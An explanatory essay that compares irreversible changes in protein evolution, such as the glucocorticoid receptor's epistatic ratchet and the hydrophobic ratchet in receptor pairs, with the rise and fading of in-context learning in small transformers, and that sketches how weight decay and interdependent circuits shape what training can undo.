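A mechanism built by selection or training may later stop being the best one available. Developers can restore an earlier version of a network from a saved copy, and Lenski's laboratory can revive its frozen bacteria. It is harder to say whether further evolution or training would undo the mechanism, a question biologists have long asked about evolution.

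### Muller's argument and Dollo's law

Muller wrote about structures that an organism can no longer lose "with impunity" in a section on what hinders "true reversal of evolution", which the Talk.Origins Archive quotes. Soon after a mutation adds a part, the opposite mutation would restore the ancestor. Once later mutations rely on the part, the same reversal produces a combination of genes that no earlier organism had and that may not work. The lineage would have to undo the later mutations first to go back safely, and it may gain nothing from doing so.

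People often confuse Muller's argument with Dollo's law. The Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed in 1893 that an organism never returns exactly to a former state, even if it returns to its former conditions, and always keeps some trace of the stages in between. Richard Dawkins reads the law as a statement about probability: a lineage is very unlikely to follow the same long path twice, in either direction. Read this way, the law applies even if the parts don't depend on one another. For example, if 37 independent changes each had an even chance of reversing, all 37 would reverse together about one time in 137 billion. Muller's argument explains why even a short reversal may be blocked.

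Unused genes also decay. In *Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes*, Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994) point out that the law implies this decay is fast, and they test this with data on how quickly genes lose their coding information. Decay would explain why a lost structure does not return, whereas Muller's argument explains why an organism can't get rid of a structure it has.

The law has apparent exceptions. Some slipper snails, for example, seem to have regained coiled shells, but the evidence comes from family trees that biologists may revise. Experiments on proteins provide more direct evidence.

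### A receptor that could not go back

In *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009) studied a protein that switches genes on when the stress hormone cortisol binds to it. They inferred and rebuilt two of its ancestors, much as Finnigan and colleagues later did for the fungal ring. The older receptor, from the last common ancestor of cartilaginous and bony fish, responded to the hormones aldosterone and deoxycorticosterone, and more weakly to cortisol. The younger one, from about 40 million years later, responded only to cortisol.

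In between, 37 amino acids had changed. Earlier work by the same laboratory had traced the new behaviour to seven of them:

- **Group X** (two changes) moved a helix beside the pocket where the hormone binds and created a bond with cortisol. This switched the receptor's preference.
- **Group Y** (three changes) removed what was left of the response to the other hormones.
- **Group Z** (two changes) stabilised the protein, which could not tolerate group Y otherwise.

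The researchers reversed these changes in the younger receptor and tested the altered receptor in hamster cells, where a working receptor would switch on a gene for a light-producing enzyme.

| Changes reversed in the younger receptor | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Cortisol only |
| X | None |
| X, Y and Z | None, even at very high hormone levels |
| X, Y, Z and one change from group W | Partly restored |
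| X, Y, Z and all five changes in group W | All three hormones |

The researchers found group W by looking for sites where present-day receptors with the ancient sensitivity had almost always kept the ancient amino acid. Only six of the other 30 changes were at such sites. The protein's structure showed that five of these six affected the helix that group X had moved. The newer amino acids fit the helix in its new position, but in the old position they would push against it or fail to hold it steady.

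The repaired receptor still needed about ten times as much aldosterone as the original to reach half its maximum response, so some of the remaining 25 changes probably also hinder reversal slightly.

Group W probably spread after group X. When the researchers put only group W's five changes into the older receptor, it needed 70 times as much aldosterone to respond and no longer responded to cortisol. In a receptor that already had X, Y and Z, the same five changes reduced the amount of cortisol needed by about nine tenths. Group W may therefore have been useful, or at least harmless, when it arrived, and it made the earlier change hard to reverse. Muller described this process, although here the interdependent parts are amino acids in one protein.

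Selection for the old function would not easily bring it back. Reversing groups W and Y without also reversing X does not restore the old function, and it usually damages the receptor's response to every hormone. Four of the five changes in group W also don't have much effect unless they are reversed in pairs. The lineage would have to cross a fitness valley to return, whereas the two changes in group X were enough to switch the receptor's preference in the first place.

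The experiment tested only the direct way back. Other mutations might compensate for group W, and selection might restore the response to aldosterone through a different structure. Bridgham and colleagues would count that as onward evolution rather than reversal. They expect other proteins to follow "a molecular version of Dollo's law" when a change of function required several interacting mutations. But they expect changes caused by single mutations, or by mutations whose effects add up, to be easy to reverse.

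A report in R&D World describes a similar result from Jeff Gore's group, which studied whether evolution could reverse between every possible intermediate state of a gene for antibiotic resistance. Once the gene had four mutations, it could not evolve back to its original state. But interactions between mutations can also open evolutionary routes. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* examined another ancient protein that controls genes. Interactions between pairs of amino acids greatly increased the number of single mutations that could switch the protein from one DNA target to another.

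### Proteins that stay in pairs

A structure can also become hard to lose without ever having been useful. In *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, Hochberg and colleagues (2020) studied the wider family that includes the cortisol receptor. The oestrogen receptors in this family join in pairs through a large patch on their surfaces. The family's ancestor, which existed more than 500 million years ago, also formed pairs.

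The researchers rebuilt the ancestral protein and found that pairing made no detectable difference to its function. Yet UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) reports that the pairing has lasted for 450 million years. When the researchers exposed the patch to water, the protein became less stable and clumped together. They explain this as a ratchet:

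1. **Pairing.** Two copies of a protein begin to stick together, which hides part of each surface from water.
2. **Hidden mutations.** Hydrophobic amino acids, which repel water, would normally make the surface unstable, and selection would remove them. In the hidden area they do no harm, so they accumulate.
3. **Dependence.** If the pair now separates, the hydrophobic patch meets water and the protein folds badly. Selection therefore preserves the pair.

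Ordinary mutation drives the second step because 21 of the 61 three-letter codes for amino acids stand for one of seven strongly hydrophobic ones. If mutation made every code equally common, about 34 per cent of hidden sites would be hydrophobic. At that rate, if the patch has 20 sites and a single protein can tolerate at most three hydrophobic ones, the protein could exist on its own by chance only about 5 per cent of the time.

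This is constructive neutral evolution with a known physical cause. Hochberg and colleagues also examined hundreds of families of protein complexes and found signs of the ratchet in most of them. The ratchet also makes useful complexes harder to lose, so this finding doesn't mean that most complexes are useless. A laboratory test could also miss a small benefit of pairing.

One branch of the receptor family did stop pairing in this way. Its proteins have an extra tail that folds over the old patch and covers it. When the researchers removed the tail from an ancestor of this branch, the proteins did not form pairs again. The lineage had come to depend on the tail instead of on pairing, so the tail was now hard to lose.

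### In-context learning that appeared and faded

Networks can lose a mechanism that still works. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 kinds of handwritten character. Each sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character to label. Three of the eight were of the same kind as the last one, so the network could look up its label in the sequence. As in the strategy coopetition experiments, each kind kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels.

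Two tests showed which method the network used. In one, the researchers gave two kinds of character the labels 0 and 1 at random, so the network could beat 50 per cent only by looking up the labels in the examples. In the other, none of the examples matched the last character, so the network had to rely on memory.

Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 training steps, when lookup was still improving. The researchers continued most of their runs to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the first test peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

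| Change to the experiment | Effect on the fading |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider layers | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More kinds of character | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More drawings of each kind, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Some kinds moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slow decline |
| A moderate penalty on large weights | No decline within the run |

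The penalty is L2 regularisation. Its effect suggests that looking up labels needs smaller weights than memorising 1,600 of them. In grokking, a similar penalty removed memorised answers after a general method had formed, whereas in the character task the general method formed first and the penalty stopped memorisation from replacing it. When the penalty was too strong, the lookup method still faded, and the model never memorised the labels.

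Singh and colleagues suspected that the two methods competed for room in the residual stream. Looking up lasted longer in wider networks, which have more room. Width did not consistently help networks trained on sequences that required looking up, which suggests that wider networks were not simply better at it. Applying the penalty only to the attention layers did not prevent looking up from fading. Applying it to the layers that process each position separately, where networks are thought to store facts, reduced the fading.

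The 2025 strategy coopetition experiments revised this account by showing that the hybrid strategy that replaced looking up answers in context still used the induction circuit's second layer. The 2023 experiments had already produced some preliminary evidence of a strategy that combined memory and context. So training did not dismantle the whole induction circuit. In the terms Bridgham and colleagues use for proteins, it changed the mechanism further rather than reversing it.

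It is less clear why memory replaces looking up when both methods work. Singh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that looking up leaves a small error because every position receives some attention, and that memory can remove that error.

### Why training may undo more than evolution can

The hydrophobic ratchet relies on mutations that alter sites with no effect on fitness. Gradient descent has no close counterpart because it doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss. A network's parts can still come to depend on one another because each adapts to what the others do, as group W adapted to the helix's new position.

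Weight decay is the main exception, because it also shrinks weights that do nothing. With plain gradient descent and a penalty of strength λ, such a weight changes at each step by

w → (1 − ηλ)w.

If ηλ is one in 10,000, the weight halves in about 6,900 steps. A weight that lowers the loss survives because its gradient counteracts the decay. The penalty therefore removes parts that no longer help, but it favours whichever solution uses smaller weights. That solution may have several interdependent parts, as it did in the character task.

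Redundancy among attention heads also makes change easier, since one head can change its function while others keep performing the old one. Gene duplication similarly lets one copy of a gene change while the other performs the original function, but only until the copies come to depend on each other.

A network can also reduce one solution while increasing another. Suppose that its output is

a · A + (1 − a) · B,

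where A and B are the answers from two separate circuits. If both answers are right, the loss is the same for every a between 0 and 1, so training can move from one circuit to the other without making any predictions worse. The falling loss in the 2023 experiments shows that those networks did not have to get worse overall while they changed strategy. The receptor had no equivalent route, because its helix could not be partly in one position and partly in the other.

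### Can a working circuit block a better one?

The mixture of A and B assumes that both circuits already exist. A shallow circuit that handles most cases may stop a better one from forming, because removing it lowers accuracy before the better one is ready. Similarly, many metals never merge into one large crystal, which would have less energy, because their atoms would first have to leave stable positions. Changing any one of a memory chip's millions of connections also makes the chip worse, although a coordinated change to many of them could improve it.

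Training makes a network's weights depend on one another, but the usual reply assumes they are roughly independent. The reply is that a network with very many weights will rarely be at a point where no small change helps, so some direction will probably weaken the shallow circuit and strengthen the general one without raising the loss.

The product model helps to show when each side is right. Suppose that the old circuit stays fixed and leaves an error e, and that the new one is a product of k parts, each with the same small value w. With weight decay of strength λ, each new part changes at about

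dw/dt ≈ e · w^(k−1) − λw.

With two parts, the new circuit grows whenever the error left by the old circuit, e, is greater than the weight decay, λ, however small the new parts are at first. With three, it grows only if the size of each part, w, is already greater than λ/e. If e is 0.01 and λ is 0.001, three parts that start below 0.1 shrink towards zero. Without weight decay they grow, but parts that start at 0.01 take about 10,000 units of time instead of 100.

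A good shallow circuit can keep a better one from forming by leaving little error to correct. Whether it does depends on the number of weights, how many parts must grow together, and whether any of them already works. In this model the old circuit never changes, but in a real network it may keep improving and reduce the error further.

None of this shows how hard it is to remove a circuit from a large language model. The 2023 experiments used small networks. The version closest to language replaced the drawings with word representations from Meta's LLaMA models, and looking up also faded in that version, sooner than it had with the drawings. Singh and colleagues suggest that natural language may delay the fading because it has many different words, some far more common than others.

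Nobody seems to have tested whether interlocked circuits in large models are harder to remove than simple ones. Researchers could continue training a model on text where neither an induction circuit nor some simpler circuit is useful, and measure how long each lasts. They would have to choose circuits that had lowered the loss by similar amounts and used weights of similar size, since a difference in either could make one circuit last longer.
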